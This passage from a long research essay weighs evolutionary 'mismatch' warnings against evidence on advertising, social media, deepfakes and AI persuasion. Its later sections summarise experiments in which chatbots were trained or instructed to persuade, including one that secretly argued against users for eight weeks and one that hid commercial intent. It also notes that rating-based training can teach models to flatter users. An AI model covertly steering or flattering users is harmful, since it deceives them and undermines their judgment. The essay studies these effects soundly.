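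The prediction about food advertising is that children who see it will eat more. *Advertising as a cue to consume* (Emma Boyland and colleagues, 2016) pooled experiments that showed people food advertisements or other material and then measured how much they ate. Children ate more after the food advertisements, by a little over half a standard deviation. This means a typical child in that group ate more than about 71 percent of those who saw other material. The average effect in adults was zero.

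In another review, Simon Russell, Helen Croker and Russell Viner (2019) estimated that children ate about 60 extra calories after seeing television advertisements, with a plausible range from almost none to nearly 120. Researchers in these experiments usually offer snacks soon after the advertisements, so the results don't show whether children eat less later to make up for it.

If the advertisements worked by triggering an evolved response to the sight of food, one might expect them to work on adults as well as children, since both have the same evolutionary history. Adults may feel the same pull and control it better, or they may have learned what advertisements are for. Either way, something that develops after birth seems to protect them, and anyone making the mismatch argument has to rule out this kind of correction.

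For cigarettes, the prediction is that young people who notice the advertising more will be more likely to start smoking. The tobacco companies long said that they were only competing for people who already smoked. Chris Lovato, Allison Watts and Lindsay Stead (2011) reviewed 19 studies that had followed more than 29,000 young non-smokers. In 18 of the 19, those who were more aware of tobacco advertising, or liked it more, were more likely to try cigarettes or become smokers.

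Teenagers who are already drawn to smoking may notice cigarette advertisements more, so these studies alone cannot establish whether advertising causes smoking. Advertising bans provide further evidence. Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka (2000) compared 22 wealthy countries from 1970 to 1992 and estimated that a comprehensive ban cut tobacco consumption by about 6 percent, while partial bans had little effect. Under a partial ban, companies can move their spending to whatever remains legal, such as sponsorship or shop displays. If advertising only moved smokers from one brand to another, a comprehensive ban should not have reduced smoking.

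Even here, the effects are modest. The prediction succeeded because campaigners named a particular group and product, and because the product was dangerous enough for a modest effect to matter.

### Small averages and large harms

A small average effect can be compatible with large harm in three ways.

A tiny effect on each person can add up over a population. In 2016 Donald Trump won Michigan by fewer than 11,000 votes out of about 4.8 million. If an advertisement shifted 0.7 percent of those votes, it would move about 34,000, or three times the margin. The calculation assumes that everyone saw the advertisement, that the effect lasted until election day and that the other side didn't advertise. All of these assumptions are false, which is why campaigns rarely get such a result. One side could come closer to it with a method of persuasion that the other lacked.

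Advertising may also start a behavior that continues without further persuasion. A viewer who forgets a political advertisement goes back to the old opinion, but a teenager who tries cigarettes because of an advertisement may become addicted to nicotine and stay addicted after forgetting it. Suppose that marketing leads 1 percent of a generation of four million to take up smoking for life. A survey of the whole generation would show a smoking rate only one percentage point higher, but that is 40,000 more smokers and perhaps 20,000 early deaths, since smoking kills up to half of long-term smokers.

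Finally, a small average effect may hide severe harm to a few people. If a television channel persuaded one viewer in 1,000 to give $50,000 to a fraudster and had no effect on anyone else, the average loss would be $50, which sounds minor. An experiment with 500 viewers would have about a 60 percent chance of including no victims, and the researchers would then probably report that the channel is harmless.

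Even a large study can miss a rare harm. If researchers observe 3,000 people and see no case of a harm, they can be about 95 percent confident that it affects fewer than one person in 1,000. But among 100 million viewers, one in 1,000 is 100,000 people. To find harms this rare, researchers have to start with the victims, as doctors do when they report a drug's side effects, and then check whether the victims had more exposure than similar people who weren't harmed.

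The advertising studies are therefore good evidence against the claim that the media can steer most people at will, but much weaker evidence about rare disasters.

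## Predictions about computers and the internet, and what happened

Predictions about computers and the internet are a closer guide to warnings about AI than predictions about television, because computers respond to their users. Four of these predictions are old enough to score by the rule used for the mass media. Only one was based on evolution from the start. The other three acquired an evolutionary explanation later, which has to be judged separately.

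### Computers as people

Reeves and Nass (1996) made an explicitly evolutionary argument in *The Media Equation*. For nearly all of human history, they argued, anything that behaved socially was a person, and anything that seemed to move toward you was moving toward you. People could safely take appearances for reality, so they came to do it automatically. They concluded that modern media "engage old brains" that have no mechanism for telling a real person from a simulated one.

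They said the effect applied to everyone, including technology experts, and that thinking would not make it go away. People can remind themselves that a film is only a film, but this takes effort and is hard to keep up. By 1996 they had 35 supporting studies. They did not predict much harm, and expected designers to use the effect to make computers more pleasant to use.

Their best-known experiment, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. People usually give a kinder answer to someone who asks "How did I do?" than to a third party who asks about that person. Students at Stanford University worked through 20 facts about American culture on a computer, took a test on them, and then read the computer's praise of its own teaching. Students who rated the computer's performance on the same machine gave it an average of 5.6, while those who used an identical machine in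 another room gave it 4.5. The computer had no voice or face and called itself "this computer" rather than "I", so the students had little reason to think of it as a person.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people at a Dutch university, using the original scripts. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".) The average was 5.7 in both rooms. The original difference was about 1.5 standard deviations, while the new data are consistent with a difference of at most about a third of one.

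Heyselaar suggests that people have become used to computers. In the early 1990s hardly anyone had used a machine that commented on their work, and the novelty may have led people to respond socially. She cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and found it less likeable and less believable each time. In other studies, children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank within three weeks.

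Her experiment did not test this explanation, because it did not compare people with more and less experience of computers. With only ten students in each group, the original result may also have been a fluke, or a modest effect that chance exaggerated.

Another possibility, which Heyselaar raises herself, is that her participants were polite in both rooms because people now assume that computers share data. Both of her groups gave ratings surprisingly close to those of the polite group in 1994, which fits this explanation. But this is weak evidence, because it compares Dutch students with American students from 30 years earlier.

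Other researchers had found limits to the theory while computers were still fairly new. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz had people chat by text with a computer program, and found that they behaved differently when they believed a person was typing. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to make a good impression on an interviewer they thought was human than on a computer. So people may carry some social habits over to machines without treating machines and humans alike.

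Those habits persist. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated a 2019 study of customer-service chatbots that wrote in a conversational style. The style still made a chatbot seem more like a social presence, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original study. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) treats the theory's core assumption as still valid, except possibly for desktop computers.

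The strong version of the prediction has therefore failed in its most famous case. If people were polite to computers in 1994, they stopped within about 30 years, far too quickly for genetic change, so learning must be able to weaken the response. Reeves and Nass denied this, and the mismatch argument about AI also requires it to be false.

Heyselaar goes further and expects people to stop responding socially to chatbots and robots within a generation. This forecast is less secure. Her participants could get used to desktop computers because the machines kept doing much the same things, but a chatbot that gains new features every year, such as a voice or memory, gives people something new to get used to.

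### Too many options

The best-known claim about excessive choice comes from an experiment at a tasting table in an upscale American grocery shop. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) put out either 6 or 24 exotic jams and gave everyone who stopped a discount coupon. More people stopped at the larger display, but only 3 percent of them bought jam, compared with 30 percent of those who stopped at the smaller one. Of everyone who walked past, about 12 percent bought jam when there were 6 kinds and fewer than 2 percent when there were 24.

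In a second experiment, people chose a chocolate from either 6 or 30 options. Those with 30 options enjoyed choosing more but were less satisfied with their chocolate, rating it 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 among those with 6. When offered payment in chocolates instead of money, 12 percent of those with 30 options accepted, compared with 48 percent of those with 6.

These results suggested that online shops, which can stock almost everything, would leave customers unable to choose or disappointed. Iyengar and Lepper did not base this on evolution. The biologist Hutchinson made an evolutionary version of the argument in *Is more choice always desirable?* (2005), reasoning that animals should cope with the number of options they normally meet, so overload is most likely when there are far more.

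The original effect has proved hard to reproduce. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, report failed attempts with jam in a German supermarket, with chocolates and with jelly beans. They then pooled 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 people. On average, a large assortment (typically about 34 options rather than 7) made virtually no difference to whether people chose or how satisfied they were. Results varied widely between experiments, but they could not find any condition that reliably produced overload.

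Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) reached the opposite conclusion in a later meta-analysis, *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*. They found a significant effect once they accounted for circumstances such as how hard the options are to compare and how sure people are of what they like. The two teams had been arguing since 2010, when Chernev's team published a critical comment and Scheibehenne's team answered it in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*.

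Much of the disagreement is about whether to ask how more choice affects people on average or how it affects particular groups. Suppose that a large assortment lowers satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations among people who know nothing about jam and raises it by the same amount among people who know exactly what they want. If researchers run equal numbers of experiments on each group, the average effect is zero, although the effect is real in both. The average depends on which experiments researchers happened to run. An average of zero still counts against the popular claim that more choice generally makes people worse off. So does the fact that when shops cut the number of products, sales sometimes rose but in many cases fell or stayed the same.

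Researchers have hardly tested the evolutionary version, even in animals. In some species, males gather in groups called leks, where females come to choose a mate. Hutchinson notes that nobody has looked for overload where his argument most predicts it, in leks larger than any that normally occur. The best evidence that too many males confuse females comes from frogs, which must pick out one call among many. But noisy choruses are normal for frogs, so this confusion does not require a novel environment.

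The evolutionary explanation of choice overload also fits poorly with how people differ. In several experiments, people with clear preferences did better with more options. If human minds could handle only about as many options as our ancestors met, 24 jams should be too many for everyone. Familiarity with the product seems to matter more than the number of options, and people can acquire familiarity.

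### Social media, status and belonging

Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, give a recent version of the evolutionary case against social media. They argue that people evolved to track their standing in small groups but now constantly see inflated signs of other people's status. This makes life seem more competitive than it is, and some people respond by chasing status obsessively, others by becoming hostile or withdrawing. The paper is a conceptual review and offers no new evidence of harm. Its account allows for both striving and withdrawal, so it needs to specify in advance who will do which.

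Economists have tested two predictions of the account: that people feel better when they leave social media, and that a population feels worse when social media arrives.

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivation freed about an hour a day and improved participants' well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Participants also knew less about the news, and they used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

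In a much larger experiment, published in 2025, Allcott and another team studied about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users before the 2020 election. They compared people who stayed off the platform for six weeks with people who stayed off for one. Emotional state improved more in the six-week group, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users. Women under 25 seemed to account for most of the benefit of leaving Instagram.

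These effects are small, and the estimates may be slightly too high or too low. Participants knew they had left the platform, and some probably expected to feel better, which could inflate the estimates. The comparison also excluded anyone too attached to a platform to leave it for the money offered, which could make the estimates too low. The experiments studied adults, so they are little help in predicting effects on 12-year-olds.

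Facebook opened to one group of American colleges after another between 2004 and 2006, which allowed researchers to study its effects on whole communities. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, and the share of students reporting depression rose by about two percentage points.

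This study is also the best evidence for the proposed mechanism. The harm was greater among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus or belonged to no fraternity or sorority. Early Facebook consisted of little more than profiles and messages, so the harm did not depend on the algorithms that later chose what users saw. The results fit an evolved concern with status, but they fit a learned concern with popularity at school equally well.

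The fiercest dispute is over whether smartphones and social media harm teenagers. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that they are a major cause of the rise in adolescent anxiety and depression since the early 2010s. He appeals to evolution, saying that children evolved to develop through free play and face-to-face contact, and that phones displaced both. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in a review for *Nature* that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and found small, mixed or null results. In her view, studies that follow children over time suggest that those already struggling use social media more, or use it differently.

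If the effect on teenagers is about the same size as the effect on college students, it accounts for only a small part of the rise in depression, which is a problem for Haidt. In a US government survey, the share of adolescent girls who had suffered major depression in the past year rose from about 12 percent in 2010 to about 25 percent in 2020. If symptoms follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.085 standard deviations, the effect on college students, would raise the share from 12 percent to about 14 percent. To account for the whole rise, the effect on girls would have to be roughly six times as large.

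Haidt reasonably answers that an experiment that removes one teenager from Instagram cuts that teenager off while everyone else stays, so it cannot measure the benefit of everyone leaving together. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that college students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if other students kept it, but would have paid about $28, on average, for everyone to give it up, themselves included. This shows that many users feel trapped, but not that the trap makes them depressed. The Facebook rollout reached whole colleges at once and its measured effect was still small, but students then did not yet have the site on their phones.

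Newer studies conflict on whether heavier social media use leads to later depression in children. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child's use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. A team at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no sign that heavier use led to later anxiety or depression. Both teams compared children with themselves over time, so differences between families cannot easily explain the different results. The teams may have measured different habits, since hours of use are a poor guide to what a child was looking at.

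Age limits come closer to testing Haidt's argument, because they apply to a whole generation. In December 2025 Australia became the first country to require large platforms to keep out children under 16. By mid-January 2026 the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the government. This figure measures compliance rather than mental health, and a child who loses one account can open another with a false age. Australia's online safety regulator has commissioned a study to follow children and their parents for at least two years. Because the law took effect across the country on the same day, the researchers will have no unaffected group of Australian children for comparison.

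Restricting phones at school does not necessarily reduce pupils' total use. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 30 English schools, some with strict phone rules and some with permissive ones, and found no difference in pupils' well-being. Pupils at the strict schools did not spend less time on their phones overall, apparently because they made up for it after school. In January 2026 researchers announced a randomized trial in Bradford, in northern England, that would limit social media for whole year groups, including pupils' friends. If Haidt is right about the trap, this trial should find larger benefits than the experiments on individuals did.

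The prediction of some harm has held up, at least for young adults. It is still unclear whether social media caused most of the rise in teenage depression. The evolutionary explanation has done little to help answer that question, since researchers on both sides would run the same trials without it.

### False news and deepfakes

After the American election of 2016, many commentators feared that false news would leave voters unable to tell truth from fiction. The fear later extended to deepfakes, which are video or sound made with software to realistically imitate people's faces or voices. In January 2024, with about half the world's adults able to vote that year, the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe global risk for the next two years. Few of these forecasts mentioned evolution, but if Reeves and Nass were right that people automatically accept what looks real,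 deepfakes should be exceptionally persuasive.

Exposure to false news was lower than people had assumed and was concentrated in a small group. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler (2020) recorded Americans' web browsing in the weeks before the 2016 election. About 44 percent visited at least one untrustworthy site, but those sites supplied about 6 percent of the news articles people read. Nir Grinberg and colleagues (2019) studied American voters on Twitter and found that 1 percent accounted for 80 percent of the exposure to false news sources.

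People are also fairly good at judging news when asked to. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay, 2025) combined experiments with about 194,000 people in 40 countries. Participants rated true headlines as more accurate than false ones by over a standard deviation. They erred more toward doubting true news than believing false news, the opposite of what we would expect if evolution had left people gullible. However, researchers usually take their false headlines from fact-checkers, and subtler falsehoods may be harder to spot.

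People do much worse at spotting deepfakes. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 studies and found that people identified them correctly about 56 percent of the time, barely better than chance. So the old assumption that a familiar face belongs to a real person does fail here, much as it did for the employee at Arup.

People can fail to spot a deepfake and still find it no more persuasive than the same claim in writing. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed invented political scandals to Americans as deepfake videos, audio clips or written headlines. Nearly half of those who saw the videos believed them, but about as many believed the same stories when they read them. The weakness therefore lies in how people judge political claims rather than in a special trust in video.

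Reviews of the 2024 elections found fewer and less effective deepfakes than forecasters had expected. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world. In half of them, nobody was trying to deceive, as when a candidate used AI to translate a speech. Most of the deceptive content could have been made cheaply without AI. Sam Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute counted 27 viral cases across the British, French and European Parliament elections and found no evidence that any changed a result.

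The pattern continued in at least one later contest. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63 percent of the vote, but a landslide is a poor test because a deepfake could have cost her several points without anyone noticing. The reviews count the cases that journalists and researchers found, and they also could not detect a shift of half a percentage point in a close race. Deepfakes have also become easier to make since 2024.

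A false claim can still do serious harm without AI or a large audience, even if only a few hundred people act on it. In July 2024 a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, in north-west England. Online posts gave him an invented name and falsely described him as an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat, and riots followed in several towns. Anger about immigration was already strong, so the posts were not the only cause of the riots.

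False news and deepfakes did not overwhelm people's judgment in the elections researchers have studied, contrary to the forecast. A more modest warning, that false claims can set off violence or fraud among a minority of people, was correct.

### Why alarm keeps coming back

People have given similar warnings about almost every new medium. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) opens with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime stories on the radio and in films, and compared their habit to an alcoholic's drinking. Many parents today would rather their children listened to radio plays than used their phones.

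Orben describes a cycle with four stages. First, a technology spreads quickly among children, and people link it to a social problem that already worries them. Politicians then take up the cause, which brings them easy publicity, and ask scientists for answers. Scientists lack a general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start again from the crudest question, whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole. Before they reach better questions, a newer technology arrives and attention shifts to it.

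In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring in restrictions on their content. Adolescent aggression continued, and people later blamed it on television, video games and song lyrics.

Familiarity seems to explain part of the pattern. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people are less likely to believe a technology corrupts the young if they have personal experience with it. Socrates complained that writing would make learners forgetful, but hardly anyone worries about that now. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* points out that portable cameras and drones set off panics about privacy that faded as people got used to them, and suggests that some present concerns about AI may fade too.

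False alarms about earlier technologies don't show that AI is safe. Orben argues that a panic usually ends because something newer comes along, not because researchers have shown the old technology to be harmless. The end of a panic is therefore weak evidence of safety. In 1935 an American expert on children listed the car among the inventions that had frightened parents by invading the home. Parents got used to cars, but road crashes, which were not what that fear was about, now kill more than a million people a year.

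Orben thinks that truly harmful technologies will eventually appear. She also warns that the past is often too different from the future for us to use it to predict what a new technology will do. Waiting for certainty is risky too, because by the time harm is obvious, people may have built so much around a technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

If people raise an alarm about every new technology, the alarm is little evidence that any particular one is dangerous or safe. The same is true of a mismatch story that fits any invention. Evidence about the particular technology is a better guide, but it is uneven across the four predictions here.

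| Prediction | What researchers found | Evolutionary explanation | Still disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People automatically treat computers as people | No politeness toward desktop computers in Heyselaar's replication; weaker social responses to chatbots persist | A response that no experience can weaken looks unlikely | Yes: habituation, or a flawed original result |
| Too many options overwhelm choosers | Average effect near zero in Scheibehenne and colleagues; a real effect under some conditions in Chernev and colleagues | Largely untested, even in animals | Yes: how common those conditions are |
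| Social media harm users by overloading their concern with status and belonging | Small average harm in adults and college students; conflicting results for children | Harmful comparison is plausible; its evolved origin is untested | Yes: how much of the rise in teenage depression it explains |
| False news and deepfakes overwhelm judgment | Not in the elections studied; serious harm in some cases | People spot deepfakes hardly better than chance, but believe them about as often as text | Partly: small effects and newer deepfakes |

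## Why people resist persuasion, and whether AI overcomes it

Advertising, campaign messages and false news have changed fewer minds than people feared. Some psychologists argue that this is because people evolved, through natural selection, to judge what others tell them. If they are right, anyone who makes a mismatch argument about AI persuasion has to show that AI gets past defences that worked fairly well against earlier media.

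### Epistemic vigilance

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) use the benefits and risks of communication to explain epistemic vigilance, the checks people make on what others tell them. People learn a great deal from each other, but a speaker's interests rarely match the listener's exactly, and speakers sometimes gain by lying. If listeners believed everything, liars would exploit them until listening did more harm than good. People still rely heavily on what others tell them, so Sperber and colleagues infer that the ability to check it evolved alongside the ability to communicate.

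Some of these checks concern the source, as listeners judge whether a speaker knows the subject and means well. They form an impression of trustworthiness from a face within a tenth of a second, and a longer look changes that impression little. Three-year-olds prefer information from people who have been right before and who seem kind. At about four, children become much warier of deliberate deception.

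Listeners also check the content of what they hear. To understand a remark, a listener has to recall related beliefs. If the remark clashes with them, the listener must either doubt the speaker or give up a belief. A speaker who expects doubt can offer reasons, and the listener can judge whether they are good. Sperber and colleagues think that reasoning evolved mainly for this exchange, which would explain why people are much better at finding arguments for their own side than against it.

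The psychologist Daniel Gilbert held the opposite view, that people automatically believe what they hear and check it afterwards. He showed people statements supposedly defining Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When he distracted people during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", people no longer automatically believed them.

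### Mercier's case and the objections to it

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, developed the idea in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, which argues that people in general are not gullible. He compares communication to diet. A koala eats almost nothing but eucalyptus leaves and doesn't need to be curious about food, while a rat eats nearly anything and has to be wary of poison. He argues that people likewise became both more open and more careful as human communication grew richer. He thinks they err more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad.

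Mercier's evidence consists mostly of failed attempts at persuasion. Chinese captors spent years trying to indoctrinate thousands of American prisoners during the Korean War, and fewer than 25 prisoners refused to go home. Nazi radio propaganda increased anti-Semitism where it was already common, but did little or even backfired where it had been rare. Mercier also argues that, contrary to popular belief, tired or distracted people become more stubborn rather than more gullible, because a mind that loses its subtler checks falls back on older, cruder ones.

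One objection is that people are bad at spotting liars. Sperber and colleagues accept this, adding that even trained people do poorly and that even three-year-olds can lie without giving themselves away. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian concluded that communication works because most speakers are honest, and that vigilance contributes little. Sperber replies in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (2013) that vigilance is largely what keeps speakers honest. Listeners don't need to catch a lie as the speaker tells it if they can find out later and stop trusting the liar.

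This reply is more reassuring about neighbours than about chatbots. A neighbour who lies has to face the people who found out. A chatbot has no social standing to lose, and each user sees only their own conversation. The company behind it can lose customers, so there is still some pressure to be honest, but it is less direct.

Another objection is that millions of people believe absurd things. Mercier answers that they rarely act on these beliefs. In 2016 many Americans said they believed that a pizzeria in Washington was the centre of a child-abuse ring. Nearly all of them did nothing about it, but one man turned up with a rifle. This makes mass delusion look less dangerous, though one armed believer can still kill people.

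The most important objection for AI is that Mercier's examples are mainly of one-way persuasion, such as radio broadcasts, where the speaker can't respond to a listener's doubts. His theory implies that people should change their minds when someone answers their doubts with good reasons, so large changes of opinion after AI conversations would refute him only if people were accepting bad reasons. Checking a claim against existing beliefs is also little use to someone who knows nothing about the subject.

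### Inherited and learned defences

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, separates the inherited parts of vigilance from the learned ones. Sensitivity to eye contact and a hesitant voice seems to be inherited, as does the tendency to judge people by their warmth and competence. Suspicion of salespeople, advertisements and political speeches is learned. Marketing researchers call the learned part "persuasion knowledge", meaning what people know about the aims and tricks of those who want to influence them.

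People can adjust a learned defence within years, as they did with advertising over the twentieth century. But inherited and learned defences overlap somewhat. Three-year-olds keep track of who has been right, which suggests that part of what people inherit is an ability to learn whom to trust. That ability could adjust to AI too, provided people find out when an AI has misled them.

### Signals that cost nothing

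Maynard's hypothesis about how AI gets past vigilance is the most developed mismatch argument about AI persuasion. Maynard starts from the idea that vigilance means watching for reasons to doubt. When people find none, they provisionally accept what they hear, because checking everything would take too much effort.

Listeners are less likely to doubt a human speaker who is fluent, warm and has nothing to gain, because these qualities are hard to fake. A person usually has to have thought about a difficult subject to talk about it fluently. Warmth takes time and attention that the person could use for something else. Someone with nothing to gain has little motive to lie.

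An AI easily displays all three qualities. A language model writes a false answer as smoothly as a true one, keeps answering for as long as the user asks, and earns no commission. Maynard calls these qualities "honest non-signals". They are honest because the system really is fluent and helpful, and non-signals because they do not indicate the knowledge or goodwill that they would in a person. Nothing triggers the user's doubt, so the user accepts the answer by default.

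Advertisers also make claims that take no effort, and people have learned to ignore most of them. Maynard replies that everyone can see an advertisement is an effortless claim from an interested party. An AI's answer looks as if it took effort, fits the user's question, and comes with no visible motive.

He adds that the problem could grow in two ways. Users may ask the AI whether an argument is sound or a source is reliable instead of checking for themselves. Developers also train models on people's ratings of answers, and because raters sometimes prefer a well-written, agreeable answer to a correct one, this training teaches models to agree with users.

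Several predictions follow. Fluency should add more credibility to AI text than to equally fluent human text, and adding hesitation or hedging should reduce this effect. People should be slower to notice flattery from an AI than from a person. More speculatively, sophisticated users may be the most exposed, because they use AI more, trust themselves to catch its mistakes, and are good at finding reasons for whatever they have come to believe.

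Maynard expects the effect to weaken when people have been warned, face an important decision, see the AI's errors, know the subject well or compare several sources. These exceptions are sensible, but having five of them would make it easy to explain away a failed test, so researchers need to specify the conditions beforehand. He also accepts that lowered vigilance may do no harm when the AI's answer is right, and calls the evidence suggestive rather than definitive. His hypothesis is about AI designed to be helpful, not deliberate manipulation, so trials in which researchers instruct an AI to persuade test it only indirectly. They do show which features of an AI change people's minds.

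### What makes an AI persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest set of trials, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 people talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They varied the model, its instructions and its training to see what made the conversations more persuasive.

Post-training, which is further training after a model has learned to predict text, made models up to 51 percent more persuasive when the researchers used it for that purpose. Better instructions added up to 27 percent. These are relative gains, so a model that had moved opinion by 8 points on a 100-point scale would move it by about 12 after a 51 percent improvement. Developers can therefore train models to be more persuasive, but these gains are far smaller than the tenfold growth every four years that one forum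 post forecast.

Making the model larger, or giving it personal details about the user, mattered less. Argyle and colleagues (2025) likewise found that tailoring messages to the recipient, or letting people discuss them with the AI, was little more persuasive than a single generic message. These results count against the view that AI persuades by exploiting each person's particular weaknesses, because knowing more about the person should then help a great deal.

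The successful methods worked by getting the model to produce more information. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes separate experiments by Hause Lin's team, in which a conversation of about six minutes moved American voters' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100. When the researchers barred the model from using facts and evidence, its persuasive effect fell by more than half, though it was presumably just as fluent and polite.

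Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. People seemed to be responding to information in the ordinary way, but some of that information was false.

### AI against champions and professionals

Maynard cites the 2025 trials as evidence that AI messages are more persuasive than human ones, but those trials mainly compared different AI systems and methods. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI directly with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not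 tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI.

The human debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The best persuaders won prizes of up to £1,000. The shifts below are relative to people who chatted about something unrelated.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
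| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Coaching let human debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance. Among people initially opposed to a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

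In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off within five to ten months. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 points to almost nothing. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. In the 2025 trials, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after one month.

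The most revealing test limited the AI to roughly human length and speed. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words in under a second. Under the limits, the AI lost its advantage and tied exactly with the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants found its arguments weaker and felt they had learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them also fell, but only about half as much.

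The slower AI was still fluent and friendly, yet it did no better than a well-prepared person, which counts against the idea that fluency and warmth lower people's guard. An older result also counts against it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports that a chatbot running Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. But the 2025 chatbot already wrote smoothly, seemed helpful and had no obvious motive. If those qualities were enough to get past human defences, it should also have been more persuasive than the video.

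They may still be necessary, since nobody in these trials tested a clumsy or hostile AI that presented 37 facts. The researchers also told every model in the attitude experiments to persuade by providing information, because that approach had been the most effective in earlier trials. The link between claims and persuasion is very close, but it comes from comparing the averages of 13 groups that also differed in other ways.

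### Covert and open persuasion

If people stop being vigilant when an AI seems merely helpful, the most dangerous persuader should be an everyday assistant that slips its views into normal conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested almost exactly this by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot. A third had the ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

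Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

An experiment on shopping had a similar result. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how often people chose a product that a chatbot was promoting. About 61 percent did so when the chatbot could promote it freely, but only 41 percent did when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, since a chatbot that must seem neutral has to leave out much of its case.

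These results go against the simplest version of the mismatch argument, in which people are helpless when they don't suspect anything. But they do not show that people strongly resisted the covert chatbot. Few people discuss economic policy with a chatbot every day, so the covert group may have seen far fewer arguments. To separate weak exposure from strong resistance, researchers would need to compare how much each group was persuaded per argument. A subject that comes up constantly, such as which products to buy or whether a friend behaved badly, would also be a harder test of resistance.

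Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. People may also resent attempts to persuade them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, found that people in the United States and Britain judge political outreach more harshly when it aims to persuade and when an AI conducts it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects outside experiments and found no evidence of any. That is informative because campaigns have had access to these models for some time, but it is not conclusive, since a campaign or intelligence agency that had found an effective method would have little reason to publish it.

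### Talking people into and out of conspiracy theories

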